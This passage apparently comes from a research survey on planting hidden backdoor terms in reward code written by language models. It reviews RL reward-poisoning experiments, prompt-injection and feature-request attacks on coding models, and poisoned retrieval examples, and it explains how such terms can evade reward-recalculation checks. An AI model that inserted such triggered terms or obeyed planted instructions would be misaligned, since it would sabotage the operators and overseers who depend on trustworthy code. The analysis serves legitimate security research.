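for every state and action, with equality for exactly the actions that were best before. In the chiller example, one can use the original value function V as Ψ. Leaving the chiller off gives equality. Starting it with a bonus of 3 falls short by 1.96, so the condition holds. With a bonus of 6, starting the chiller exceeds V by 1.04, and no other choice of Ψ can rescue it, because the best action has changed.

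A reviewer who finds that a term has no effect in one simulator learns little about its effect in another. Suppose the owners install a chiller that can stop sooner, and the future loss falls from 4 to 1. The threshold drops to 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, which is below the bonus of 3, so anyone who retrains the controller with the old reward code gets a policy that follows the bonus.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any two environments, a reward that depends on the next state can match the honest reward on average in the first and take any chosen average values in the second, wherever the environments behave differently. This worst-case result doesn't show whether a language model would ever write such a reward, but it is a reason to check reward code again before reusing it.

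### What an attacker can't do with reward code alone

Unlike ordinary malicious software, which can sit unused in a product until a certain date, a hidden reward term can affect the policy only during training, because the finished policy runs without the reward code. This limits the attacker in several ways.

An extra reward term can change behaviour only if the condition that triggers it occurs in training. If the simulator never produces that condition, the term is zero on every step and the policy learns nothing from it. The policy may still behave strangely when it meets the condition in the real plant, but the hidden term won't be the reason.

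The policy also has to try the attacker's action often enough while the condition holds. In a training run of a million steps, a flag set on 0.5% of steps is present 5,000 times. If the half-trained policy starts the unneeded chiller on 1% of those steps, it receives the bonus about 50 times. If the flag is set on only one step in 100,000, the expected number of tries falls to 0.1, and the policy will most likely never receive the bonus. The attacker therefore wants a trigger that occurs often enough for the policy to learn from it but is still rare enough to escape testing.

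*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) examines how exploration affects two kinds of attack. An adaptive attack adjusts the false rewards in response to the learner's progress, while a fixed attack bases them only on the state, the action and the next state. Ordinary reward code can carry out only a fixed attack, because it has no access to the learner's current estimates. Under certain conditions, the number of steps an adaptive attack needs grows polynomially with the number of states. For a fixed attack, it can grow exponentially, because the learner may take that long to try every action in every state. These results are for worst-case environments and a simple learner that explores by sometimes acting at random. A cooling plant that passes through most of its usual conditions every week would be easier to attack.

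The policy must also be able to observe the condition. A simulator may track quantities that the reward code can read but the policy can't. If the chiller flag is one of them, starting the chiller earns an average bonus of 0.03 but lowers the reward by 4.96 every time, so the policy leaves it off. The bonus would have to exceed 4.96 / 0.005 = 992 to change that, and the policy would then start the chiller all the time, which would be easy to notice.

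Leaving a variable out of the policy's inputs is only a partial defence, because other inputs sometimes indicate its value. If the flag marks a heatwave, for example, the outdoor temperature is evidence of it. If starting the chiller loses 4.96 in reward whether or not the flag is present, and earns a bonus of 6 when it is, then starting it raises expected reward once the flag is at least 83% likely given the policy's inputs (4.96 / 6 ≈ 0.83).

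Finally, an attacker who controls only the reward code can't insert a trigger into the observations, so the trigger has to be something the simulator already produces. Many backdoor attacks do insert one, for example by adding a small patch to an image during training and again when the attacker wants the bad behaviour.

In the reward-only attack on simulated robots by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, this limit applied during training but not afterwards. They chose triggers that normal policies rarely encounter, such as a cart more than 0.5 units to the right of centre, or a hopping robot with its head bent between 3 and 4 degrees. In testing, they placed the cart at the trigger position themselves and altered the head angle in the robot's observations, neither of which an attacker with only the reward code could do.

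### How large a change does an attacker need?

The flip condition covers one bonus on one action. An attacker who can change rewards everywhere has more options, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues calculated limits for the case where no single reward may change by more than Δ. Applied to the chiller example, their formulas give two thresholds:

- below (1 − γ) × 4.96 / 2 ≈ 0.025, no attack can make the policy start the chiller reliably;
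- above (1 + γ) × 4.96 / 2 ≈ 4.94, some attack always can.

Between these values, whether the extra term changes behaviour depends on the environment and on how the attacker spreads the changes. A bonus of 3 for starting the chiller doesn't change behaviour on its own, but it does when combined with a penalty of 3 for leaving it off, because the two total more than 4.96. The lower limit is so small because changes on many later steps can add up.

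As a defence, Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action beats the others by a wide margin. This helps if something limits how much an attacker can change each reward, but someone who writes the reward code can choose a bigger bonus.

### Which environments resist poisoning?

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, found an exact test for a class of problems called linear Markov decision processes. In these problems, a list of numbers called features describes each combination of state and action. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the probability of reaching each next state is also a linear function of them.

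The attacker can change each reward after seeing what the learner did. It tries to make the learner follow a chosen target policy in nearly every episode, while keeping the total change to the rewards growing more slowly than the number of episodes. A problem is attackable if this is possible for every learner whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero.

The test is to find false reward weights that make the target policy's action beat every alternative by as wide a margin as possible in every state the policy visits. The weights can't exceed a set overall size, and the target policy's own actions must keep their true rewards. If the widest possible margin, ε*, is above zero, the problem is attackable. Otherwise it is what Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call intrinsically robust. A standard optimisation program can compute ε*.

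An attacker cannot always use false rewards to make a learner prefer a chosen action. Suppose the learner models reward as a straight-line function of pump speed. The attacker can tilt the line to make either full speed or the lowest speed look best, but not half speed, because no straight line is higher in the middle than at both ends. Since the actions share features, false rewards for one also change the learner's reward estimates for the others.

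Robust here means that an attack is possible, but the total change to the rewards has to grow at least in proportion to the length of training. That would matter to someone who tampers with reward signals one at a time and hopes to go unnoticed. It is little obstacle to someone who edits reward code, since a single added line applies on every step without further effort.

The attack that works in the attackable cases carries over better. Although the attacker in this model can react to each step, the false reward is a fixed function of state and action, so someone could write it as code. It changes the rewards only for actions other than the target actions. In the chiller example, this would be a penalty of 6 for leaving the chiller off when the flag is present. Once the policy has learned to start the chiller, the penalty almost never applies, and its average falls to about zero, compared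 with 0.03 for the bonus. Someone who looked only at the averages late in training could miss it.

Real control problems are rarely linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a neural network to learn approximately linear versions of four simulated tasks. In one task, the attacker wanted a running robot to go backwards, and in another, the attacker wanted a car to climb the wrong hill. Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task, when the test classed a version as attackable, and failed in 88% to 93% of cases when it classed a version as robust.

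The same tasks received both verdicts because the network learned somewhat different features each time. Resistance therefore depended on the learned features as well as on the robot or the car, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that it may not hold for the original, non-linear task. The targets were also whole new behaviours rather than ones that appear on 0.5% of steps.

The effect of a hidden reward term depends largely on whether the learner can tell flagged steps, where the term is triggered, from ordinary ones. If the flag has its own feature, a false reward can affect flagged steps only. When the two kinds of step look nearly the same, the false reward also changes the policy's normal behaviour. A neural network that receives the flag as an input can usually learn to separate them, so the owners of a cooling plant shouldn't count on that similarity for protection.

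## What have experiments shown about planting behaviour through rewards?

Several research groups have used false rewards in simulation to plant triggered behaviour in a trained policy. Most of them also gave the attacker abilities beyond controlling the rewards, such as altering what the robot observes. Results vary widely, and attacks that almost always work in video games often fail on simulated robots.

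### Walking robots that fall on cue

The attack by Zhang, Lu and colleagues comes closest to a hidden reward term, because it changes only the rewards during training and uses physical positions as triggers. They tested it on two simulated robots that learn to move forward with PPO. Hopper has one leg and three motorised joints, and Walker2D has two legs and six joints. The attacker wanted the robot to fall over when the trigger appeared. The trigger was a slight bend of the head for Hopper and a backward lean of more than 34 degrees for Walker2D.

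The attacker first trains a normal policy. The target policy acts in the same way except in triggered states, where it sends the motors a fixed command that topples the robot. The false rewards have to make the target policy's action better than every other action by a margin ε, while changing the true rewards as little as possible. To find them, the attacker keeps a separate estimate Q̄ of how good each action is. After each batch of training data, the attacker calculates

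Δ(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ · Q̄(s′, a′),

where r is the true reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the target policy's action there. Adding Δ to the true reward makes the attacker's estimate come true. The attacker then adjusts Q̄ to keep the target action ahead by ε, and shrinks Δ wherever that action is already far enough ahead.

In the main results, averaged over five repeats, the tampered Hopper lost 2.18% of its usual reward without the trigger and 82.31% with it. The tampered Walker2D lost 4.59% without the trigger and 71.27% with it. Untampered robots scored within about 5% of their usual reward when the trigger was present, so the odd posture alone did not make them fall.

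The two robots' main figures come from different settings, ε = 0.5 for Hopper and 0.25 for Walker2D. At 0.5, Walker2D lost 25.57% of its reward even without the trigger, which an ordinary performance test could reveal. A setting of 0.25 would have worked for both, since Hopper then lost 6.72% without the trigger and 85.01% with it. But the loss without the trigger doesn't grow steadily with ε. Hopper lost more than 22% without it at the two lowest settings, 0.01 and 0.1. An attacker with only one attempt would need some luck to get a policy that looked normal.

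Zhang and colleagues also revised their false rewards as the policy learned, which ordinary reward code can't do. Someone could in principle freeze the finished network and paste it into the reward code, though Zhang and colleagues did not test a frozen version. A block of network weights would also look out of place among a few lines about speeds and distances.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to what reward code could do. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole by pushing left or right, and the attacker wanted it to push right whenever it was in the trigger position. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with three cruder ones:

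- a fixed penalty for any other action in triggered states;
- the maximum reward for the target action and the minimum for any other;
- random bonuses and penalties of limited size.

All three planted the backdoor. The policies scored at least 490 out of 500 without the trigger and at most 16 with it. The fixed penalty and the maximum-minimum rule each fit in a single conditional statement.

The learned method's advantage was that it made smaller changes in triggered states, 1.64 by the paper's measure, compared with 4.00 for the fixed penalty and 5.00 for the maximum-minimum rule, because it also made slight changes in ordinary states. Smaller changes help an attacker whose altered numbers must pass a statistical check, but someone who writes the reward code may not need them. However, CartPole has only two actions and is among the easiest tasks in the field. Zhang and colleagues did not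 report trying the cruder rules on the walking robots, and they note that failures such as losing balance are relatively easy to teach.

### Triggers that need no attacker on site

In 2024, Jiang, Liu and Kong attacked controllers whose rewards include a safety rule (*Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems*). Designers of these controllers write the requirements as a logical formula, such as "eventually reach the goal and always stay clear of hazards". A standard calculation turns the formula into the reward, a number that is positive when the robot's path satisfies the formula and negative when it doesn't.

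Jiang and colleagues distinguish active from passive backdoors. An active backdoor has a trigger that never occurs naturally, so the attacker must alter the robot's observations to set it off. In their tests, the trigger was an acceleration reading of 5. A passive backdoor is triggered by a state the robot reaches on its own, which in their tests was coming within 0.3 distance units of a hazard. Both kinds have a strong version, in which the attacker also replaces some of the robot's actions during training, and a weak version, in which the attacker cannot. The weak passive attack changes only the rewards, and nobody has to set it off later.

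In the passive attack, the robot loses 50 points when it enters the area near a hazard. Inside that area, its reward is the opposite of the original formula, so it does best by missing the goal and breaking the safety rule. It earns 50 points when it breaks the rule. The entry penalty discourages the robot from seeking out hazards to collect this bonus.

Jiang and colleagues also calculated how large the 50-point figure has to be. It must exceed γ|Θ| / (1 − γ), where Θ is the lowest value of the original reward in the trigger area. With γ = 0.99 this is 99 times |Θ|, so 50 is enough if Θ is no lower than about −0.5. This is a worst-case version of the rule that a bonus must exceed what the policy loses by earning it.

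The attacks were tested in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, on a simple robot trained with PPO for ten million steps. The attacker could tamper with between 0.5% and 2% of the training steps. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test episodes in which the robot broke the safety rule.

| Task | Weak passive, 0.5% of steps | Weak passive, 2% | Strong passive, 2% | Weak active, 2% | Weak active, 2%, no trigger |
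|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 24.8 | 41.2 | 51.4 | 50.6 | 11.3 |
| Drive fast in a circle between walls | 12.8 | 28.8 | 36.8 | 40.8 | 12.2 |
| Push a box to a goal | 48.4 | 83.2 | 99.4 | 48.4 | 24.2 |
| Touch the right button | 33.8 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 77.2 | 20.1 |

When 2% of steps were tampered with, changing only the rewards produced violations in 29% to 89% of episodes. Some of these would probably have happened anyway. The tables give no violation rate for an untampered policy, but the last column gives the tampered policies' rate without the trigger, which is a rough substitute because they should then behave normally. The weak passive attack at 2% produced 2.4 to 4.4 times as many violations with the trigger as without it. It was less effective against two other learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC, with violation rates of 7% to 60%.

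The strong version did better because the attacker could show the policy the harmful action, while in the weak version the policy had to find it by trial and error. Reward code shares the weak version's limitation. But a hidden reward term would apply throughout training, not just on 2% of the steps, so these figures may understate what it could do.

The passive attack is also the easiest of these to notice. Robots often come near hazards, so an engineer who counted collisions in ordinary tests would see far too many, though they might attribute them to poor training. Jiang and colleagues measured stealth by the robot's progress towards its goal outside the trigger area. In a reward-writing loop, a fitness function that measured only such progress might not reveal the problem, but one that penalised collisions would probably cause the loop to reject the reward.

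### Near-certain success in video games

Most research on backdoors in reinforcement learning has used tasks with few possible actions, such as Atari games. TrojDRL, one of the earliest attacks, adds a small patch to the game image on some training steps. On those steps, it replaces the reward with +1 if the policy takes the attacker's chosen action and −1 if it doesn't. In its strong version, the attacker also replaces some of the policy's actions during training.

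In *SleeperNets* (2024), Rathbun, Amato and Oprea proved that no fixed pair of rewards, +c for the target action and −c for any other, works for every task. Suppose the target action earns c and ends the episode, while the alternative earns −c but leads to a state where the policy can earn c on every later triggered step. With a discount factor close enough to 1, the alternative is worth more. Raising c doesn't help, because it raises the value of both. A fixed bonus can also spoil normal behaviour, because a policy that earns c at each triggered step may take a longer route to the goal to encounter more triggers.

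These proofs don't rule out a hidden reward term, because reward code can vary the size of a bonus from state to state and its author may know the task well. But the proofs do suggest that an attacker can't assume a bonus that worked in one simulator will work in another.

SleeperNets proposes its own attack, also called SleeperNets, which avoids this problem by waiting until an episode ends. The attacker then adds the trigger to a few of the stored observations and rewrites the rewards. At each triggered step, the attacker subtracts an estimate of the rewards that came later, so that the return from that step depends only on whether the policy took the target action. The attacker also corrects the previous step's reward so that encountering the trigger neither helps nor hurts the policy. Ordinary reward code can't do this, because it calculates each reward before the later ones exist.

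Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on six tasks, including two Atari games, changing lanes to let a vehicle join a motorway, and trading Bitcoin. SleeperNets had an attack success rate of 100% on all six while tampering with at most 0.5% of training steps. A version of TrojDRL that did not alter the policy's actions had success rates from 57.2% on the motorway task to 99.8% in the game Breakout. In car racing, this version of TrojDRL also cut the policy's normal performance to about a quarter of its usual level.

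Subtracting later rewards at the triggered step was often unnecessary. Rathbun and colleagues removed this subtraction but kept the correction to the previous step, which also relies on hindsight. With the larger of two bonus sizes, SleeperNets still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on four of the six tasks, but its success rate fell to 83.5% on the motorway task and 22.3% in car racing. A simple bonus may therefore be enough when the policy has few actions to choose from. All six tasks had few actions because Rathbun and colleagues converted continuous controls, such as steering, into short lists of options.

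### The same attacks on robot control

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* shares three authors with the SleeperNets paper and tests both attacks on continuous controls, where the policy sets each motor to any value between −1 and 1. It compares them with Daze, a new attack that works through the simulator. The attacker tampered with 0.3% of steps in the Atari games and 1% in the robot tasks, all of them in simulation. The table gives attack success rates.

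| Task | Type of control | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Daze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | Short list of actions | 88.2% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Frogger | Short list of actions | 95.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Pacman | Short list of actions | 98.6% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Breakout | Short list of actions | 98.5% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Half Cheetah, a running robot | Continuous | 20.3% | 3.3% | 92.4% |
| Hopper | Continuous | 25.6% | 7.5% | 94.1% |
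| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | Continuous | 65.5% | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Wheeled robot at a crossing | Continuous | 65.5% | 99.8% | 92.3% |
| Robot waiter carrying a ball | Continuous | 5.4% | 74.5% | 93.2% |

On the first three robots, TrojDRL also seriously damaged normal behaviour. The tampered Half Cheetah policy had a benign return (its reward with no trigger present) of 604, compared with 1,736 for a clean policy. SleeperNets left the benign return close to normal on these robots, but its policies had barely learned the backdoor.

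SleeperNets may have failed partly because the target action is harder to hit in Half Cheetah than in an Atari game. An Atari policy has to choose the right action from a handful. An attack on Half Cheetah counted as successful only if all six motors were within 0.2 of −1, which a policy that set each motor at random would achieve about once in a million tries. This is the simplest explanation, but it doesn't account for TrojDRL's failure, because the test used TrojDRL's strong version, in which the attacker supplies the target action during training.

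The design of the false reward may also have mattered. To adapt the attacks to continuous control, the researchers based the reward on the distance between the policy's action and the target, measured on whichever motor was furthest off. A policy would therefore get no credit for improving the other five motors. However, Daze succeeded even though it uses the same distance to set how severely it punishes the policy. The paper also lists only one size of false reward, 5, for all tasks, whereas the SleeperNets paper used sizes from 0.05 to 40 depending on the task, so better tuning might have helped. The researchers found that more tampering often reduced benign return without improving the success rate, so it apparently would not have helped.

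The paper does not establish the cause, but it suggests that reward-based attacks may need new methods for continuous control. Daze's success shows that these policies can learn a precise triggered action. The trigger on the first three robots was an extra number in the observations, much like the chiller flag, so a clear signal isn't enough if the false reward is poorly designed.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* and Zhang and colleagues measured different things, which may explain why their results on Hopper seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues made this type of robot collapse by changing rewards alone, and they measured the lost reward. Many wrong motor commands will make a one-legged robot fall, but *Beware Untrusted Simulators* counted only commands close to the target. Zhang and colleagues could also change rewards at every step, including ordinary ones.

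For robot control, this suggests that causing a general failure is easier for an attacker than causing a particular movement. Precise movements may still not be safe from hidden reward terms, because Eureka and Text2Reward are designed to teach them. Their rewards guide a robot through a continuous motion in small steps, which the adapted attacks did poorly. A cooling plant has both on/off and continuous controls. Starting an unneeded chiller is closer to pressing a button in a game, while setting a water temperature is more like setting a motor.

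### Attacks that leave the rewards alone

Daze plants behaviour by tampering with the simulator, without reading or changing rewards. If the policy doesn't take the target action when the trigger appears, the simulator replaces the policy's actions with random ones for a few steps. Random actions usually earn little reward, so the policy learns to take the target action when it sees the trigger. The attacker considered here can't tamper with the simulator used in training, so Daze is evidence that a policy can learn this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't show whether reward code could teach it.

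The researchers also ran Daze policies on real robots. In one test, a Turtlebot2 was supposed to let another robot pass before driving over a crossing. When a plus-shaped piece of foam hung in its view, it kept going and crashed. In the other, a Fetch robot carrying a ball on a plate spun left and dropped the ball when the same shape was in view. The paper provides videos and speed recordings of these runs but no success rate on real hardware.

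Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, measured how often backdoor attacks succeeded on a real robot, a TurtleBot3 that steers by camera and laser scanner. They trained the policies in simulation, tampering with 5% of the steps, then placed a printed patch on the floor as the trigger. TrojDRL succeeded in 34.5% of trials and SleeperNets in 21.3%. With TRPO, another learning algorithm, the rates were 43.9% for TrojDRL and 11.9% for SleeperNets. Their own attack, which doesn't change the reward function, succeeded in 83.5% of trials, and in 76.3% with TRPO.

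These results also suggest that reward-based attacks are weak when controls are continuous, but the printed patch makes the cause harder to identify. The patch looks different on a real camera as the light and angle change, and the laser readings differ on every run. TrojDRL and SleeperNets may have trained the policy to respond to the trigger as intended, but the robot may then have failed to recognise it.

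### What each attacker could touch

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fox in the Henhouse* that many of these attacks are unrealistic, because someone who can already read and rewrite a victim's rewards has so much access that an attack would be unnecessary. They instead use a rogue opponent, trained in advance, that the learner practises against in two-player games. The opponent makes a certain series of moves as the trigger, and if the learner responds as the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The learner's own unaltered reward then reinforces the response. With triggers in 3% of training, the attack success rate peaked above 90%.

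The objection is fair for attacks on stored rewards, which require access to the training computer. It is weaker for a reward-writing loop, where a language model reads text from several sources and writes the reward code. An outsider who can influence that text might change the rewards without breaking into the training computer.

The table shows what each attacker could do, with a hidden reward term in the last row for comparison.

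| Attack | Rewards | Observations | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Changes stored rewards throughout training | Reads them in training; sets the trigger in tests | Reads them |
| Jiang and colleagues, weak passive | Changes them on up to 2% of steps | Reads them | No control |
| Jiang and colleagues, weak active | Changes them on up to 2% of steps | Changes them in training and in use | No control |
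| Jiang and colleagues, strong versions | Same as the weak version | Same as the weak version | Replaces some during training |
| TrojDRL | Changes them on triggered steps | Adds the trigger in training and in use | Replaces some in the strong version |
| SleeperNets | Changes them after each episode | Adds the trigger in training and in use | Reads them |
| Daze | No access | Adds the trigger through the simulator | Replaces some with random ones |
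| Huang and colleagues | Can't change them; uses estimates based on them to choose which steps to tamper with | Adds the patch to camera images | Trains the policy towards chosen ones |
| Liu and colleagues | No access | No access to the learner's | Controls only the opponent's |
| Hidden reward term | Sets the formula before training | Reads what the simulator makes available | Reads what the simulator makes available |

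Jiang and colleagues' weak passive attack applies best to an attacker who controls only reward code, because its false rewards follow a fixed rule based on the robot's state and its trigger occurs naturally. The cruder CartPole rules also apply, but the evidence for them comes from a very easy task. Zhang and colleagues' results on walking robots show that rewards alone can plant a backdoor in continuous control, but they don't show that a fixed formula can do it.

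Reward code can't add a patch to an image, so the Atari results apply to it only if the simulator already produces something that can serve as the trigger. An attacker could then write TrojDRL's simple reward rule as code, but not SleeperNets' corrections. Daze and the attacks by Huang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues need access that reward code doesn't give.

None of these experiments included a selection step like Eureka's. A tampered reward with a 2% loss, as in Hopper, might well survive such a step, but the 26% loss in Walker2D at the higher setting would be a much greater disadvantage.

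An attacker who writes reward code can evade one check more easily than most of the attackers in the table. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* argues that reward tampering is relatively easy to detect, because defenders can check that the rewards are what they should be. Recalculating the rewards from the reward code will expose changes to the stored numbers, but it won't expose a hidden term in the code itself, because the recalculated rewards will match the stored ones.

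## Could prompts or retrieved examples bring in a hidden term?

Prompts or retrieved examples could probably bring in a hidden term, although nobody appears to have tested this on reward code. An attacker who can't edit the reward code may still be able to edit something the language model reads before writing it. In experiments on ordinary software, planted text has often changed the code that models wrote, and a single bad example has sometimes been enough.

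Planted text can be an *injected instruction*, a request that the user didn't make. The model may comply, but it may also refuse or mention the request in its answer, where somebody could read it. Planted text can also be a *poisoned example*, finished code that contains the attacker's change but no request. The model may copy the change along with the rest of the code.

### Injected instructions

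*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) describes tests of 314 injected instructions on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The attacks aimed to make the agent run harmful commands and succeeded 66.9% to 84.1% of the time, depending on the software project.

The model in a reward-writing loop usually returns only a function, so an attacker gains less from influencing it than from influencing a model that can run commands. But a request for one more reward term looks much less suspicious than a request to run a harmful command, so the model may be less likely to refuse it.

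Coding agents often comply with risky requests. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) reports a small test in which adding injected instructions to risky tasks cut the agents' refusal rate from 18.5% to 13.5%. The attack success rate stayed about the same (54.4% without injections, 53.3% with them), so the drop in refusals led to more failed attempts rather than more successful attacks.

Injected instructions can also produce behaviour that depends on a robot's state. In *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2025), language models steered simulated four-legged robots out of a room. The attacker, who supplied the controller, added one rule to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the user doesn't see. The rule required the model to order an emergency stop if the robot's recent moves included a certain sequence of three.

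The researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2-72B and Gemma-3-27B with three robots and three room layouts. After 20 steps, they inserted the sequence into the robot's record of its own moves. The attack failed in only one trial, when a robot that started near the door got out before step 20. Without the sequence, the robots usually escaped in at least eight of ten attempts.

The result resembles a backdoor from a hidden reward term, because the robots behaved normally until the trigger appeared. But here the model was the controller and could check the rule at every step. In a reward-writing loop, the model would have to turn the rule into code, where a reviewer could see it, and the policy would then have to learn it. Stopping is also a reasonable action for a robot, so the models had little reason to refuse.

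### The task description

The task description, which the model reads in every round, is the easiest text to check because it is usually only a sentence or a short paragraph. The user may write it, but Ma and colleagues copied theirs word for word from the benchmarks' code repositories where they could, which gave the repositories' contributors some control over the prompt. They also copied mistakes, such as a description of the DoorCloseInward task that is about opening a closed door.

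In a company, the description may also include requests from outside it. *Usability as a Weapon* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who submit feature requests to a software project. They ask for something useful that is easier to provide with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaw. A programmer passes the request to a language model, which writes working code that contains the flaw.

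To write these requests, Li and colleagues had a language model compare a secure solution with a common insecure one and list the insecure one's advantages, such as simplicity. The model then wrote requests that called for those advantages. A second model rejected requests that were too obvious.

They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and the chat versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on 75 tasks, and counted only tasks that the model had first solved securely. The last column below covers Gemini-3-Flash-Preview on Python tasks.

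| What the request asked for | Attack success rate across the four models | Successful attacks that existing tests missed |
|---|---|---|
| An extra feature | 81.8–85.7% | 36.8% |
| Simpler, faster or lighter code | 56.4–61.2% | 55.8% |
| Flexibility at the expense of security | 91.7–98.1% | 9.3% |

These success rates include retries. Requests for an extra feature worked only about half the time on the first attempt. Requests for simpler or faster code that had worked on DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on the other models only 5% to 16% of the time, so an attacker would need to know which model the victim uses. Li and colleagues did not test any defences.

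Similarly, a request to keep the cooling plant's reward simple might lead the model to leave out a penalty for switching chillers on and off too often. But that would be a missing term, and its effects would appear all year round. An attacker who used only the description to get a state-conditioned bonus into the reward would probably have to mention the condition, and a careful reader could then ask who wanted it.

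### Environment code and documentation

Eureka's prompt contains simulator code in every round. The simulator's developers can change this code, and so can anyone who distributes a modified copy. Eureka's trimming script keeps only the part that computes the observations, so an instruction hidden in a comment would reach the model only if the comment were in that part. A reviewer would then find it in a page or two of ordinary code.

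A comment can cause trouble without containing an instruction. Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka on a humanoid in another simulator, where the observations were a single list of 376 numbers. The reward code had to refer to these numbers by position, and a long comment explained what each one meant. As printed in the paper, the comment lists one hip angle at position 19 instead of 10, so two different angles share a position. The mistake did no obvious harm, and Eureka's reward still produced a faster humanoid than the official reward (7.68 against 5.92). If an attacker mislabelled a position on purpose, the model might write a safety penalty that looks sensible but responds to the wrong observation.

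MLREF could preserve an error about what a variable means. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the model first lists the variables in the environment code, with their types and meanings, and then reuses this list every time it revises the reward modules. A false meaning could stay in the list even if someone corrected the code during the run.

Text2Reward uses an expert's summary of the environment and a list of helper functions. Both are short enough to review, but a user who downloads them has to trust whoever wrote them. The notes for one set of tasks also recommend staged rewards, written as nested if-else statements. Xie and colleagues found that rewards with clear stages often worked better, but an extra condition would not look unusual in code written this way.

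False documentation can also lead a model to use the wrong function. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes ImportSnare, an earlier attack that planted documentation to make models import software the attacker controlled. If a reward used such software, a reviewer would see an ordinary function call, and the harmful code would be in another file. However, an attacker who could already run code on the training computer would have little need for a hidden reward term.

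Planted text also has to produce code that runs. In their survey of attacks on robots, Huang and colleagues note that many common tricks for bypassing a model's safety training fail because the resulting plans contain functions that don't exist. A reward term that used a missing variable would also fail. Eureka would drop that candidate, and Text2Reward would return the error message to the model so it could fix the code. An outsider who can't see the simulator would therefore have to guess which variables it has.

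### Text2Reward's example library

The example library gives an attacker a more direct route because it shows the model finished reward code. Each entry pairs an instruction with its reward code. Experts can write the first entries, and Text2Reward can then add rewards it has generated. Anyone who can add to the library, or who publishes one for others to download, can plant an entry.

When a user enters a new instruction, a separate model converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Text2Reward compares this list with those for the stored instructions, picks the most similar instruction, and adds it and its code to the prompt as an example. Xie and colleagues used one example because of limits on prompt length. They also excluded the expert's code for the task at hand so that the language model couldn't copy it.

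The system compares only the instructions, so an attacker could pair an ordinary instruction with doctored code without making the system less likely to choose the entry.

The model seems to copy examples closely. The table compares rewards for two cube tasks, lifting a cube to a set height and picking one up and moving it to a goal position.

| Reward | Bonus for finishing the task | Bonus for grasping the cube |
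|---|---|---|
| Lifting, written by experts | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Lifting, written by the model with an example | 5 | 1 |
| Picking, written by experts | 5 | 1 |
| Picking, written by the model with an example | 2.25 | 0.25 |

Xie and colleagues don't say which example the model saw when it wrote each reward. But the model's lifting reward has the same bonuses as the experts' picking reward, and its picking reward has the same bonuses as their lifting reward, so the experts' reward for one task was probably the example when the model wrote the reward for the other.

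The model also copied a whole term into a task where the experts hadn't used it. The reward it wrote for opening a cabinet door includes a penalty for large movements, with a weight of one millionth. The experts' cabinet reward has no such penalty, but their reward for pushing a chair does, with the same weight and code comment. The penalty was too small to matter much, but the model could copy a larger term in the same way if the new task had the variables it needed.

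Copying can affect how a robot does a task. When the task was to turn on a tap, the model did better without an example. Xie and colleagues explain that the reward it wrote on its own let the robot push the handle with one side of the gripper. With an example, the model rewarded turning the handle only while the robot grasped it, much as the cube rewards do. GPT-4 wrote all these rewards in 2023, and newer models may copy less.

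The model reads the example when it writes the first reward. Any term it copies becomes part of the reward code, which later prompts include along with the user's comments. A reviewer who reads the first prompt can see the full example, but a user who only watches videos of the robot sees neither the example nor the code.

### Experiments with poisoned examples

Programming assistants often retrieve examples in a similar way. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that a single poisoned example, meaning one with a security flaw, left about 48% of the code generated by CodeLlama vulnerable under one retrieval method. Adding more poisoned examples hardly changed the code's score on a similarity measure, so a check based on that measure would have missed the problem.

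The attack probably didn't cause all of this 48%, because language models often write insecure code without one. Gadey and colleagues cite a study in which 62% of model-written C programs had vulnerabilities, even though no example had been planted.

Their own attack, CodePoisonRAG, is closer to a hidden reward term because the attacker chooses the flaw. The attacker takes sound code for a task users are likely to request, adds the flaw, and labels the code as safe in comments. The attacker plants only one entry per task and doesn't know the victim's library, retrieval method or model.

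Gadey and colleagues made 85 such entries in Java and C and mixed them with 12,053 clean ones. All 85 ranked among the top three results for their tasks, and the attack success rate was 80% to 93% across three models. In their tests, CodeGuarder, a defence that adds advice about relevant security flaws to the prompt, reduced the success rate to between 40% and 71%.

Text2Reward uses only the top retrieved example, so a poisoned entry would have to rank first. If it did, the prompt would contain no clean example alongside it.

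In the experiment most like a poisoned reward example, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tampered with examples that teach a language model to write robot programs (*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*). The model wrote a program with a hidden fault only if the user's request contained a certain word, and the fault took effect only if the robot then saw a certain object. Obidov and colleagues give the word "slowly" and an object called a "helmet dog" as one such pair.

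Liu, Zhou and colleagues improved their examples over several rounds, using one language model to judge the resulting programs and another to reword the examples' text without changing their code. They argue that they needed this process because simpler methods didn't produce the faulty programs accurately. The attack worked on GPT-3.5-turbo, Davinci-002 and Gemini, in tasks such as household planning and moving objects with a robot arm. They also demonstrated it on real vehicles.

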